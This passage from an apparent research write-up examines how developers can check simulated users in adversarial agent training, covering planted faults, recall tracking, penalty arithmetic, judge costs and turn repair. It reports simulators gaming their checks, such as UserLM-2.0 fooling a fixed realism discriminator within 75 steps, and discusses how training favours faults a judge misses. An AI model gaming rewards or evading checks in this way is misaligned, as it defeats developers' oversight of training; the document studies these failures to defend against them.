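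The researchers also designed their suite with these ten faults in view, using the older suites' failures to motivate it, and then tested it on the same faults. The older suites had no such advantage, so a fairer comparison would use faults that another team had chosen and kept secret. *SynthTools* (2025) has a milder version of this problem. Its judge of simulated software tools made only 3 errors on 200 deliberately mismatched cases, but its developers had first refined it on hand-made examples until it caught each type of error.

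Alternatively, one can test a check on faults that simulators have produced by themselves. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, did this with labelled failures from earlier runs. GPT-5.2 judged every example correctly in three runs, perhaps because the set contained only failures that people had noticed, which left out subtler ones. In later use, 42.4% of the trials it flagged had at least two types of error. Planted faults usually come one at a time, so a check could have lower recall on them than on ordinary simulator errors.

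Adversarial simulators are a different matter, because training favours faults that the check misses. None of the ten faults was optimised in this way.

### Which invalid turns are missing?

None of the ten faults is incoherent like turn A, purely abusive like turn B or meant to be impossible to satisfy like turn D. A user who switches to Chinese, for example, still makes sense, and a capable agent can reply in Chinese.

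The inherited grudge comes closest to an adversarial user, because a simulated user with this fault keeps asking for corrections when the work already meets the requirements. The traveller in turn D similarly rejects a flight that fits the real goal. SWE-Together's count of corrections detected the grudge well, with a win rate of 0.77, but a traveller who declines one offer and leaves would hardly affect that count.

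Swapped goals are most like turn C. The opening message still contains the real request, but later messages steer the agent towards something else, as if a traveller asked for a flight after 11:00 and then pushed for the 08:10. Early stopping can deprive the agent of information, just as withholding a booking number does. Five other faults mostly help the agent: removed constraints, front-loading, debugging, favouritism and approval of broken work. A simulator rewarded for the agent's failures is therefore unlikely to learn them.

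The ten faults cover goal-seeking better than the other criteria that Sharma and colleagues give their judge. Swapped goals also test self-consistency to some extent, but no fault specifically targets repetition. Sharma and colleagues also instruct their judge to reject users who sound like "an API auditor, benchmark adversary, or prompt optimiser". This fault is worth planting too, since adversarial training could plausibly produce it.

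### A routine for a training run

To cover these gaps, developers can plant turns like A to E throughout training:

1. Choose goals from many tasks, so that the check isn't tested on a single booking.
2. At each checkpoint, a saved copy of the simulator in training, have the simulator play each goal normally and then with one planted fault.
3. Pair each invalid turn with a similar valid one.
4. Confirm that each fault took effect, using a program where possible and a person or a separate judge otherwise.
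5. Mix the planted conversations with the simulator's own at a known rate, without telling the checks which are which.
6. Record recall separately for each type of fault, and the false-positive rate on the valid turns.
7. Remove the planted conversations before calculating rewards, so that neither the agent nor the simulator trains on them.

The valid partners should differ from the faults in as little as possible:

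| Planted fault | Valid partner |
|---|---|
| A: word salad | A badly spelt message that contains a usable request |
| B: insults only | E: swearing with a booking number |
| C: two contradictory departure times | A new departure time that the hidden goal calls for, with the old one withdrawn |
| D: insisting on an impossible price | The same price as an opening bid, after which the traveller accepts the 13:40 |

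Developers can insert the turn for A or B into an existing conversation. D needs a live agent, because part of its fault is how the traveller responds to the next offer. A program can look up the cheapest suitable flight and set the false limit just below its price.

The current simulator has to write most of the planted turns, because recall on a fixed set can't change unless the check does, apart from random variation in the verdicts. A small fixed set is still useful as a control. If recall falls on that set, the check has changed, perhaps because a provider updated the model behind it. If recall falls only on the new turns, the simulator's style has changed in a way that the check handles less well.

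With 100 planted examples of a fault, a measured recall of 80% is compatible with a true recall of about 71–87%. With 400 examples, the range narrows to 76–84%. Planting 100 examples of each of the four faults, plus 400 valid partners, takes 800 conversations per checkpoint. In a run with 512 conversations per step and a checkpoint every 50 steps, that adds about 3% to the total number of conversations.

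Averaging recall across the faults would hide the most important failures. A check that catches every case of faults A and B, 80% of fault C and none of fault D has an average recall of 70%, but a simulated user could learn in training to exploit fault D without losing any reward.

Tracking recall also shows what a change in the number of flagged conversations means. Suppose a check flags fewer conversations as training goes on. The simulator may be behaving better, or the check may be missing more. For one type of fault, developers can estimate the true share of invalid conversations:

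invalid share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With invented figures for two checkpoints:

| | Step 100 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own conversations flagged | 6% | 4% |
| Recall on planted faults | 80% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Estimated share invalid | 5.1% | 5.3% |

The flagged share fell by a third, but the simulator didn't improve. The estimate assumes that the simulator's own faults are as easy to catch as the planted ones. If training has already taught the simulator to write faults that the check misses, the true share is higher than the estimate.

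## What happens when the simulator learns to pass its checks?

A check whose recall falls from 80% to 40% during training can still deter invalid turns if the penalty for a flagged conversation is large enough. The penalty needed depends on how much the simulator gains from invalid turns.

### When invalid turns pay

Suppose the simulator earns 1 when the agent fails and 0 when it succeeds, and loses a validity penalty P whenever the check flags the conversation. It can play in two ways:

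- With valid play, the agent fails with probability v, and the check wrongly flags the conversation with probability f.
- With invalid play, the agent fails with probability d, and the check flags the conversation with probability r.

Here f is the false-positive rate and r is recall, both counted per conversation. The average rewards are:

valid play: v − f × P

invalid play: d − r × P

Invalid play earns less only if d − r × P < v − f × P. When r is greater than f, this means:

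P > (d − v) / (r − f)

Suppose invalid play always makes the agent fail (d = 1), valid play does so 40% of the time (v = 0.4), and the check wrongly flags 10% of valid conversations (f = 0.1).

| Recall on invalid play | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 0.86 |
| 50% | More than 1.5 |
| 30% | More than 3 |
| 20% | More than 6 |
| 10% or lower | No penalty works |

At 10% recall, the check flags valid and invalid play equally often, so a penalty can't separate them. Below 10%, raising the penalty favours invalid play. With these figures, even the penalty of 5 that Sharma and colleagues used would stop working once recall fell below 22%.

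Recall matters only on the invalid turns that the simulator currently sends. The check from the last section averages 70% recall but misses every impossible price. A penalty just above 1 looks sufficient at that average, but recall is zero if the simulator now sends only turns like D. At a penalty of 1, it then earns 1 per conversation from these turns, compared with only 0.3 from valid play.

A very large penalty can also deter the simulator from difficult valid play. Suppose the simulator can play an easy customer, with whom the agent fails 20% of the time and the check flags only 2% of conversations. This earns 0.2 − 0.02 × P, which is more than difficult valid play earns once P exceeds 2.5. With a penalty of 6, the simulator would therefore learn to play the easy customer. If recall is below 34%, every penalty large enough to deter invalid play also deters difficult valid play.

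The penalty needed also rises as the agent improves. Training can teach an agent to handle a rambling customer, which lowers v, but not to fulfill a request for a flight that doesn't exist. If v drops from 0.4 to 0.1 while recall stays at 80%, the penalty needed rises from 0.86 to 1.29.

Developers can also reduce d by scoring honest refusals as successes, as in the corrected scores for turn D. Once d is below v, valid play earns a higher reward even without a penalty.

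### A fixed discriminator lasted 75 steps

UserLM-2.0, which researchers at Cornell University and Microsoft Research released in October 2026, shows how quickly training can get round a check. They trained it for realism, and its reward doesn't depend on how well the assistant does. An adversarial simulator would also have an incentive to make the assistant fail.

As *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes, the researchers first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write the users' side of real chatbot conversations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning for 156 steps of 512 conversations each, or about 80,000 conversations in total. The reward for each conversation was:

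reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

- **Quality** is 1 if the conversation passes the three basic checks described earlier (copying, repetition and role-switching), and 0 otherwise.
- **Coverage** is the share of the goal's parts that the user conveys, according to a language-model judge.
- **Naturalness** is 1 if a discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise.
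- **Termination** is +0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying everything, −0.2 if it ends too early, and 0 if it never ends it.

The discriminator was a small classifier, about a twentieth of the simulator's size. In early experiments, the researchers trained it once and left it unchanged. Within 75 steps, the simulator was earning the maximum naturalness reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Its message lengths and turn counts had narrowed to a range that reliably passed this particular discriminator.

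The researchers compared this with other ways of rewarding naturalness. Two versions used the 9-billion-parameter judge described earlier. In one, the judge rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and in the other, it predicted which of two conversations was real. A third version had no naturalness reward, and a fourth retrained the discriminator every 25 steps.

They then measured naturalness with three detectors:

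- a new discriminator trained separately on each simulator's output
- a general discriminator trained on the output of all the simulators
- Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text

A conversation passed if at least one of the three gave it a score of 50% or more.

| Version | Naturalness pass rate | Mean score, new discriminator | Mean score, Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 25.3% | 50.7% |
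| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6% | 34.4% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Judge rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Judge picking the real conversation | 24.5% | 1.0% | 23.1% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 9.4% | 59.2% |

Using a fixed discriminator or a judge to reward naturalness gave worse results than using no naturalness reward. With the judges, messages eventually averaged as many as 400 words per turn. The simulator had learned to score well on the check in a way that made its conversations easier for other detectors to recognise.

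### What retraining did and didn't fix

Half of the material for each retraining came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in the run. The researchers tested every version of the discriminator on conversations from every stage. Each new version recognised the simulator's earlier output, but the simulator then learned to fool it too and continued to fool the older versions.

Recall therefore rises when the discriminator is retrained and falls as the simulator adapts. At 512 conversations per step, the simulator has 12,800 conversations to adapt between retrainings. Developers should measure recall just before each retraining, when it is likely to be lowest. In the earlier example, a penalty of 2 works only while recall stays above 40%, so they would need to retrain before it falls to that level.

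The 71.8% pass rate overstates how natural UserLM-2.0 became. It is only 3.6 points higher than before reinforcement learning, and the improvement comes from Pangram. The score fell from 25.3% to 9.4% with the new discriminator and from 50.7% to 36.1% with the general one. Real conversations averaged 96.4% with the new discriminators.

Retraining still limited the loss of realism, and the simulator did better on all three detectors than it did with no naturalness reward. The other rewards made it much better at following its task, with coverage rising from 76% to 88%. The share of conversations that passed the paper's full validity test, which combines quality, coverage, a proper ending and naturalness, rose from 27.8% to 46.2%.

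As another safeguard, the researchers limited the final choice to saved checkpoints with adequate coverage and picked the one whose message lengths and turn counts were closest to those of real users. Neither statistic was directly part of the reward. A simulator that gamed its reward by writing longer messages would do worse on this test even if its reward kept rising.

### Making the reward harder to game

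The first defence is to multiply the other three parts by the quality score, so a simulator that fails the quality check earns nothing. If the researchers had added the quality score instead, that simulator could still have earned up to 2.2 points from the other parts.

For an adversarial simulator, the equivalent is to give no reward for a failure when the check flags the conversation. In the earlier example, valid play would earn 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 on average, if false alarms are equally common whether or not the agent fails. Invalid play would earn 1 − r, where r is the check's recall, so withholding the reward deters invalid play only if recall is above 64%. At lower recall, the simulator must also be penalized for flagged conversations.

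The quality judge was 85% accurate on hand-labelled examples and made no mistakes on the valid ones. About three-quarters of the examples were faulty, so it missed roughly a fifth of the faults. The true miss rate may be higher, because the researchers chose the best of ten prompts. Code also catches verbatim copying, so the judge didn't have to find every fault itself.

The second defence is to give the coverage judge a fuller goal than the simulator gets, so that a simulator scores poorly if it merely paraphrases its instructions. The simulator might receive one sentence saying it wants help planning a cybersecurity workshop, while the judge receives a numbered list of what a user with that aim would ask for. The researchers wrote the list so that a user could infer each item from the short version.

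This is hard to copy for customer service. The simulator playing the traveller has to know the $120 limit, or it would have to invent one. Developers can hide the judge's marking rules, such as how many idle turns are allowed after a suitable offer, but the simulator can still learn them by trial and error from the reward for each conversation.

The simulator ended 82.8% of its conversations with the termination reward, but only 32.6% without it. But a deduction of 0.2 would be far too small for an adversarial simulator, which could gain a full point by ending the conversation before the agent had what it needed.

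The checks are strict enough that only 80.2% of real conversations passed the full validity test. Every real conversation passed the naturalness check and, by default, the ending requirement, so the failures came from the quality and coverage checks. If all these conversations were in fact valid, f would be about 0.2. At 80% recall, the penalty needed in the earlier example would then rise from 0.86 to about 1. At 20% recall, the test would flag valid and invalid play equally often, so it could not deter invalid play.

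The pass rate of real conversations is also a useful upper limit for simulators. On the quality check alone, 87.9% of real conversations passed, compared with 95.8% to 98.0% for the three simulators trained with a fixed discriminator or a judge. Those three were also the least natural in the comparison. When a simulator passes a check more often than people do, developers should look for gaming as well as improvement.

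### A judge that did improve realism

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator with a language-model judge and found that people became more likely to mistake its replies for real ones. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* therefore draws too broad a conclusion when it recommends limiting the use of such judges to assess naturalness because they were ineffective in its experiments.

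Their judge was a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 44 times the size of the one in the UserLM-2.0 experiments. It read a person's earlier messages and two possible next replies, one real and one simulated. It then gave a score from 1, if the real reply seemed much more likely to be human, to 7, if the simulated one did. The reward was:

reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn the same reward of 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap after the simulator gamed the reward in preliminary runs, since replies that seem more human than a real person's are suspicious. They also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one, which guards against the growth in length that occurred in the UserLM-2.0 experiments.

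In one test, 360 participants tried to pick the real reply from pairs containing one real and one simulated reply. On chatbot conversations, they picked the simulated reply 49% of the time before reinforcement learning and 57% after. On Reddit discussions, the figure rose from 41% to 50%, although a simulator rewarded for matching the content of the real reply did about as well, at 52%.

The larger judge, the cap, the length penalty and the person's message history could each explain the better result, and no experiment separates their effects. The task was also easier to control, because the simulator wrote one reply at a time and the judge could compare it with the real reply.

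The 57% figure may reflect some gaming. A perfect imitation would score 50%, and the margin of error is 5 points, so people found the simulated replies slightly more convincing than real ones. Wang and colleagues also warn that a simulator could learn to exploit a judge's blind spots.

### Realism or evasion?

When a discriminator gets worse at detecting simulated users, the simulator may have become more like a real user, or it may have learned to avoid the cues the discriminator uses. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) simulated users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They had evidence from outside the discriminator that helps distinguish these two explanations.

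They began with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained it on 160,000 real sessions, and then repeated these steps three times:

1. Generate simulated sessions and train a new discriminator to distinguish them from real ones.
2. After each user message, record the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the session is real.
3. Find the two messages in each session that reduced this estimate the most, and generate eight alternatives to each.
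4. Train the simulator to prefer the most convincing alternative, provided that it raises the estimate and the rejected message lowers it.

A message's score is the change it causes in the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the session is real. If a message reduces p from 0.6 to 0.3, the log-odds fall from 0.41 to −0.85, so the message scores −1.25.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this method prevents reward gaming because the simulator learns from a fixed set of comparisons in each round, so it can't keep testing the discriminator for weaknesses during training. This should reduce gaming, but the simulator still learns the discriminator's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

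The table shows how well each round's new discriminator performed after ten turns, measured by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). It also shows how often people identified the real session in a pair, and how closely the simulator's results matched real use. To measure that match, a language model counted faults, such as repetitive questions or unempathetic replies, in 14 chatbots' conversations with real and simulated users.

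| Simulator | New discriminator | People correct | Correlation with real fault rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 0.80 | 67% | 0.53 |
| After round 1 | 0.58 | 64% | 0.69 |
| After round 2 | 0.51 | 56% | 0.82 |
| After round 3 | 0.34 | 55% | 0.78 |

The discriminator always did better than chance after ten turns, but it was close to chance after the first message, with a correlation of 0.06. People were close to guessing by the end. The simulator also became better at predicting which chatbots had more faults with real users. Evasion alone wouldn't produce that improvement, so greater realism is the more likely explanation.

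A simulator that has only learned to evade an old discriminator should still be easy for a new one to detect. Zhu and colleagues' new discriminators did steadily worse, but a new discriminator trained on UserLM-2.0's final output did better than one trained on its output before reinforcement learning.

The evidence still has limits. The correlation of 0.82 comes from only 14 chatbots, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.94. The model that counted faults was also unreliable, since a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of the faults it flagged. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether simulated users could predict the effect of a change to three chatbots. They say the trends agreed for all three, but one chatbot's fault rate rose in simulation and fell slightly with real users. That test used the simulator from before the first round.

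The ambiguity is greater in their experiment on MultiWOZ, which didn't compare the simulator's success rates with those of real customers. Over three rounds, the share of successful conversations fell from 98.3% to 93.0%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simulated users may have become less compliant and therefore more realistic, but the share could also have fallen because the simulated users failed to complete their tasks more often. An adversarial simulator produces this ambiguity constantly, because its reward rises whenever the agent fails.

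### Why difficult customers can look fake

A realism discriminator is also a poor validity check for an adversarial simulator. Suppose 2% of real customers hold back a detail until the agent asks twice, and the simulator always does. If this is the only difference and the training data is half real and half simulated, an accurate discriminator should give conversations with this behavior about a 2% chance of being real (0.02 / 1.02). It would flag all of them, even though they are all valid.

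In the penalty calculation, f is then close to 1. The penalty would push the simulator back towards typical customers, so the agent would get little practice with difficult ones. One solution is to compare the simulator only with real customers who are difficult in the same way, so that the discriminator has to rely on other differences.

That requires a lot of data. UserLM-2.0 set aside 3,200 real conversations to train the first discriminator alone. Zhou and colleagues' study of τ-bench would provide 495 conversations, and only a few of them would show any particular kind of difficult behaviour.

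### Good agreement before training, poor recall after

These failures contrast with the strong agreement between Sharma and colleagues' judge and their annotators, partly because the judges had different tasks. Sharma and colleagues' judge checked for specified faults, such as repetition or deliberate obstruction. The small judge in the UserLM-2.0 experiments had to recognise natural conversation in general, and was right only 71% of the time even before training began.

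Agreement on a fixed sample measures how often a judge errs on that sample, but training changes which conversations the simulator produces. Suppose a judge catches 95% of invalid conversations at the start, because there are 100 equally common kinds and it always misses 5 of them. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the ratio of missed conversations to caught ones, since only the missed kinds escape the penalty.

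| Rounds of training | Missed kinds, as a share of invalid conversations | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

The judge hasn't changed, so it would agree with people on the original sample as well as before. The doubling rate is invented, but an increase follows from rewarding whatever the judge misses. A small blind spot therefore matters more in training than in evaluation, where most simulated users aren't rewarded for exploiting it.

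Sharma and colleagues warn that their search could exploit a judge if one had to decide whether the agent succeeded. Their validity verdicts already carry this risk. They also report that a larger search budget lowers the agent's success further. The search could be finding better valid tactics, or more invalid conversations that the judge accepts. People would have to read new samples at each budget to find out which.

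None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to train a simulated customer to defeat an agent, so we can only extrapolate how fast such a customer would learn to evade a validity judge.

The simulator could learn to pass its checks in fewer than 75 steps, because a false price limit is a small change in wording that works against any agent. A program that searches the list of flights is harder to fool, since changing the style of a demand doesn't make a missing flight appear. Its weak point is still the translation of the user's words into constraints.

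## How should the checks be combined, and what do they cost?

A search of the flight list catches the impossible price in turn D but misses the insults in turn B, while a toxicity filter does the reverse. Developers therefore need several checks, and they have to decide which conversations to run each one on and what to do when one flags a turn.

### The checks side by side

The costs below are calculated for one conversation with 20 user turns, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 for any check that needs a language model.

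| Check | What it needs | Cost | Delay | Faulty turns caught | Typical false alarm | Easiest way past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters | The user's text | Under $0.001 | Almost none | A, B | Booking codes and slang, sometimes E | Polite, fluent obstruction |
| Realism discriminator | Many real conversations | Under $0.001 | Until the end | Probably A and B | Unusual but real customers | Text that suits an out-of-date version |
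| Judge, once | Transcript, criteria, hidden goal | $0.011 | Until the end | A, B, C, sometimes D | Details that the user confirms instead of volunteering | An invented change of mind |
| Goal tracking, every turn | Transcript, criteria, hidden goal | $0.038 with caching | Seconds per turn | C, and D once the traveller refuses the 13:40 | A change of mind that the goal allows | Endless side questions |
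| Satisfiability check | User's demands, database, policy | $0.03 | Seconds per turn | C, D | An old demand that the checker should have dropped | Vague demands |
| Human review | All of the above | $5 to $27 | Hours or days | A to D | Blunt or scripted behaviour | Faults too rare for the sample |

The first two costs are rough estimates for running small models on the developer's own computers. The satisfiability figure is based on using 500 input tokens and 50 output tokens to translate each turn into constraints. The search itself costs almost nothing.

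Human review costs $5 per transcript if two readers earn $30 an hour and each take five minutes, but five minutes could be optimistic. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that watch first-person video and use tools, reports that annotators completed 2.2 tasks per hour. Two readers at that pace would cost $27. Those annotators had to work out the correct tool calls for each task, which is harder than reading a transcript but similar to looking up whether a demand can be met.

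### What judging costs

A judge that runs after every turn has to reread the whole conversation each time. Suppose each user turn and the agent's reply come to 200 tokens together. The judge reads 200 tokens after the first turn, 400 after the second and 4,000 after the twentieth:

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 200 × 210 = 42,000 tokens

Judging each conversation once at the end takes only 4,000 tokens. For 64,000 conversations, Jain and Sandhu's example run size, that totals 256 million tokens, compared with 2.7 billion for repeated judging. Simulated users also reread the conversation before each message. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, Gemma 31B read an average of 43,696 tokens per conversation.

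Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku, and OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists its everyday model at the same prices as Sonnet. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs more than Haiku, at $0.30 and $2.50.

The next table gives the cost of checking 64,000 conversations at these prices. The estimates add 1,000 tokens to each prompt for the criteria and the hidden goal, and 100 output tokens for each verdict.

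| When the judge runs | Tokens read per conversation | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 5,000 | $704 | $35 |
| After every fifth turn | 14,000 | $2,048 | $102 |
| After every turn | 62,000 | $9,216 | $461 |
| After every turn, with caching | 62,000 | $2,445 | $140 |
| Once, for a random tenth of conversations | 5,000 | $70 | $4 |

Running a Gemma 31B simulator for the same conversations costs about $1,100. Judging once with Sonnet costs less, but judging every turn without caching costs about eight times as much.

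Caching saves money because each prompt begins with the text of the previous one. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, for Sonnet 5.5, one-twentieth of the normal price to reread it. The judge stores 5,000 tokens per conversation and rereads 57,000, so the input cost falls from $0.124 to $0.018. Developers have to put the criteria and the hidden goal first in the prompt and the transcript last, because a change to the prompt makes all the stored text after it unusable.

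Caching does not reduce the price of the judge's output. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, judging every turn with Sonnet costs about $15,200 even with caching, while judging once costs about $1,340.

Providers also offer discounts to customers who can wait. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that it processes in the background. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists discounts on background requests of 30% for a two-hour completion window and 40% for an eight-hour window. These discounts work well for audits but are awkward for rewards, because each reward must be computed before the simulator's next update. A run of 64,000 conversations, at 512 per step, has 125 steps, so waiting two hours at every step would add more than ten days.

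Judging a random tenth of the conversations is enough to estimate how many are invalid. But it is a weaker deterrent to invalid turns than judging every conversation, because the simulator's penalty for a flag would have to be ten times as large to have the same average effect.

### Most flags are wrong

Suppose a check reads 10,000 turns, of which 2% are invalid, and has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

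| | Turns | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 200 | 180 |
| Valid | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

Only 27% of the flagged turns are invalid. Discarding a whole conversation at its first flag would be even more wasteful, since 64% of conversations with 20 valid turns (1 − 0.95²⁰) would contain a false alarm if errors are independent.

A second check on the flagged turns removes most of the false flags. If it has the same accuracy as the first and makes independent errors, it confirms 162 of the 180 invalid turns and about 25 of the 490 valid ones. This means 87% of the confirmed flags are correct, but overall recall drops from 90% to 81%. Even if every flagged turn comes from a different conversation, having Sonnet judge all 670 conversations costs about $7.

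### Why shared errors matter

The improvement is much smaller if both checks make the same mistakes. Suppose both tend to flag terse customers, so the second check confirms 60% of the first one's false alarms. It then confirms the flags on 294 valid turns along with those on the 162 invalid ones, and only 36% of the confirmed flags are correct.

Shared errors also limit recall when developers flag every turn that fails either check. Two checks with 90% recall and independent errors would together miss only 2 of the 200 invalid turns. If the second check misses 80% of the 20 turns that the first one misses, they would together miss 16. Adversarial training would favour turns like those 16.

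Adding criteria to one judge doesn't necessarily solve this. A judge that accepts a false claim about Airplane Mode, as in Jain and Sandhu's telecom tasks, can easily repeat that mistake on several criteria. Comparing the claim with the log of tool calls reveals that it is false.

Combining checks works best when they draw on different evidence. A text filter uses the wording, a goal tracker uses the private instructions, and a satisfiability check uses the database. The goal tracker and satisfiability check can still share errors if one language model extracts the user's demands for both. If it misreads "fifty", for example, both get the wrong price limit.

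### Cheap checks first

Developers should run the checks that take little compute on every conversation and use them to reject obvious faults. Conversations that pass should still go through the checks that take more compute. Turn D passes every text filter, so it would never reach a judge that was given only the conversations those filters flagged.

The agent's score is a better guide to where to run the expensive checks. An invalid turn helps an adversarial simulator only if the agent fails, so developers can run these checks mainly on failures. They still need to check a sample of successes for faults that help the agent, such as the simulated user revealing information too early.

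Suppose the agent fails 40% of the 64,000 conversations, or 25,600. A reasonable order would be:

| Step | What it reads | Calculated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format rules and text filters | Every turn | Under $64 |
| 2. Haiku judge, with caching | Every turn | $140 |
| 3. Sonnet judge, once per conversation | Failed conversations | $282 |
| 4. Satisfiability check, using Sonnet to translate | Failed conversations | $768 |
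| 5. Two human readers | 300 conversations, including some that every check passed | $1,500 |

The total is about $2,700. Human review accounts for more than half of it, even though people read fewer than one conversation in 200. Using a weaker judge to save a few hundred dollars makes little sense if it gives reviewers more disputed cases to read.

The satisfiability check can run during all the conversations instead, for $1,920. This costs more but catches an impossible demand before the agent wastes the rest of the conversation on it.

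### What to do after a flag

| Response | Effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the conversation | Neither model learns from it | The simulator has no reason to stop |
| Resample | A new conversation replaces it | Typical users replace unusual ones |
| Repair the turn | The conversation continues with a rewritten message | The rewrite removes a valid difficulty |
| Exclude it from the agent's update | Only the simulator learns from it | A false alarm costs the agent useful practice |
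| Penalise the simulator | The simulator becomes less likely to repeat the turn | False alarms push it towards easy customers |
| Stop the run | Developers look for the cause | A false alarm delays all training |

When a second check confirms a flag in a finished conversation, a good default is to penalise the simulator and exclude the conversation from the agent's update. That way, the agent doesn't learn from an impossible task, and the simulator learns not to create one. If the agent made its mistake before the faulty turn, a person should review the conversation instead.

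#### Repairing a turn before the agent reads it

King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, tested repairing the replies of simulated programmers who ask a coding agent to fix software. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model drafts each reply from a written bug report. The same model then checks the draft for invented facts and violations of its instructions, such as a claim to have run code that the simulated user can't run. If it finds an error, it gets another prompt to rewrite the reply.

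Human annotators labelled 120 dialogues with this step and 120 without it. With the step, the share of fully correct dialogues rose from 82.5% to 97.5%, and the share of correct turns from 84.1% to 99.1%.

Without the check, 15.9% of turns and 17.5% of dialogues had a fault. If the faulty turns had been spread evenly, far more dialogues would have contained one, so most faulty turns must have been in a few dialogues. Catching a simulator's first mistake might therefore prevent several more.

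EgoBench divides the work among three roles. An Actor drafts the user's message, an Evaluator accepts or rejects it, and a Summarizer keeps a short record of the conversation and the remaining tasks. The Evaluator asks four yes-or-no questions:

- Does the user remain a customer, instead of acting as the service agent?
- Does the message follow the instructions without adding anything unsupported?
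- Does the user resist misleading suggestions?
- Does the user correct contradictions and return to the task after a digression?

If any answer is no, the Evaluator gives the reason and the Actor generates another message. The share of conversations in which every turn passed all four criteria rose from 89.4% to 97.7% with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B simulating the user, and from 94.0% to 96.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Liu and colleagues measured this with a judge that used the same four criteria, so the gain may partly reflect messages tailored to them. King and Flanigan's human labels are stronger evidence that repair works.

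Neither study trained its simulator to make the agent fail. When developers do, they must penalise the original draft as well as repair it. If they only replace turn D's "$50" with "$120", the simulator will probably keep writing "$50". The checker must also be a separate model or a frozen copy, so that training can't teach the simulator to approve its own most rewarding turns.

#### Changing the simulator or stopping the run

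Sometimes the fault is in the training set-up, and penalising one conversation at a time won't fix it. In *EAU*, a coding agent (mostly Claude Opus 5) reads the training logs and transcripts at regular intervals. It can then change the simulated user, the rewards or the training settings, or restart the run.

On ColBench, where an agent writes code for a user with a hidden reference solution, the coding agent stopped and restarted the first three runs. Its record of the next two shows why transcripts matter:

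- A faulty counter ignored turns in which the agent both asked and answered a question, which left 41% of conversations deadlocked. Repairing the code was the right response, since penalties for the simulator couldn't have helped.
- Letting the user reveal three facts per reply instead of one caused it to disclose the reference solution in replies of 837 characters. The coding agent reversed the change.
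- Having the user volunteer information twice as often raised the success rate, but the agent's question rate fell from 40% to 26%. The coding agent reversed this too, although the success rate alone would have favoured keeping it.

A small Qwen model trained this way succeeded in 60.0% of ColBench tasks, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier training method. But the comparison didn't match total compute or isolate the effect of changing the simulated user, so it doesn't show how much that change helped. *EAU* also doesn't report what the coding agent cost to run, and its simulated users were not adversarial.

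One of its safeguards would suit adversarial training well. The system let the coding agent make the training harder only after the trained agent's recent success rate had reached 80%, and rejected four attempts to do so before then. A similar rule could stop an adversarial run when flags suddenly increase or the checks start missing planted faults. The run could then resume from an earlier checkpoint after someone has found the cause.

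### Which users disappear?

A strict filter can raise an agent's measured success rate by removing users the agent serves badly. Suppose half of the simulated users are ordinary and half are difficult but valid. The agent succeeds with 80% of the ordinary users and 40% of the difficult ones, so its overall success rate is 60%. The filter wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary conversations and 60% of the difficult ones.

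| | Ordinary | Difficult | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations before filtering | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Conversations after filtering | 490 | 200 | 690 |
| Successes after filtering | 392 | 80 | 472 |

The success rate among the conversations that pass the filter is 68% (472 / 690), although the agent hasn't improved. If developers train only on these conversations, the share of difficult users in the training data also falls from 50% to 29%. Resampling has the same problem if the replacements go through the same filter, because conversations with difficult users are less likely to pass.

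A filter can distort the results even within one type of user. Customers often repeat themselves because the agent has misunderstood them, so a rule against repetition removes more failures than successes. If the rule wrongly flags 20% of failures and 5% of successes, an agent that succeeds in 60 of 100 valid conversations keeps 57 successes and 32 failures, and its success rate appears to be 64% instead of 60%.

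Jain and Sandhu warn that even a simulator that follows its instructions closely can under-represent real users, dialects and accessibility needs. Developers should therefore report the agent's success rate with and without the flagged conversations, and have people read some flagged ones from each type of user.

They should also log each check's flag rate by user type and training step, along with the agent's result and the response to the flag. An overall rate can hide a large change in a small group, as these invented figures show:

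| User type | Share of conversations | Flagged, steps 1–25 | Flagged, steps 101–125 | Real customers of this type flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Impatient | 18% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Writing in a second language | 2% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 2.8% | 3.1% | |

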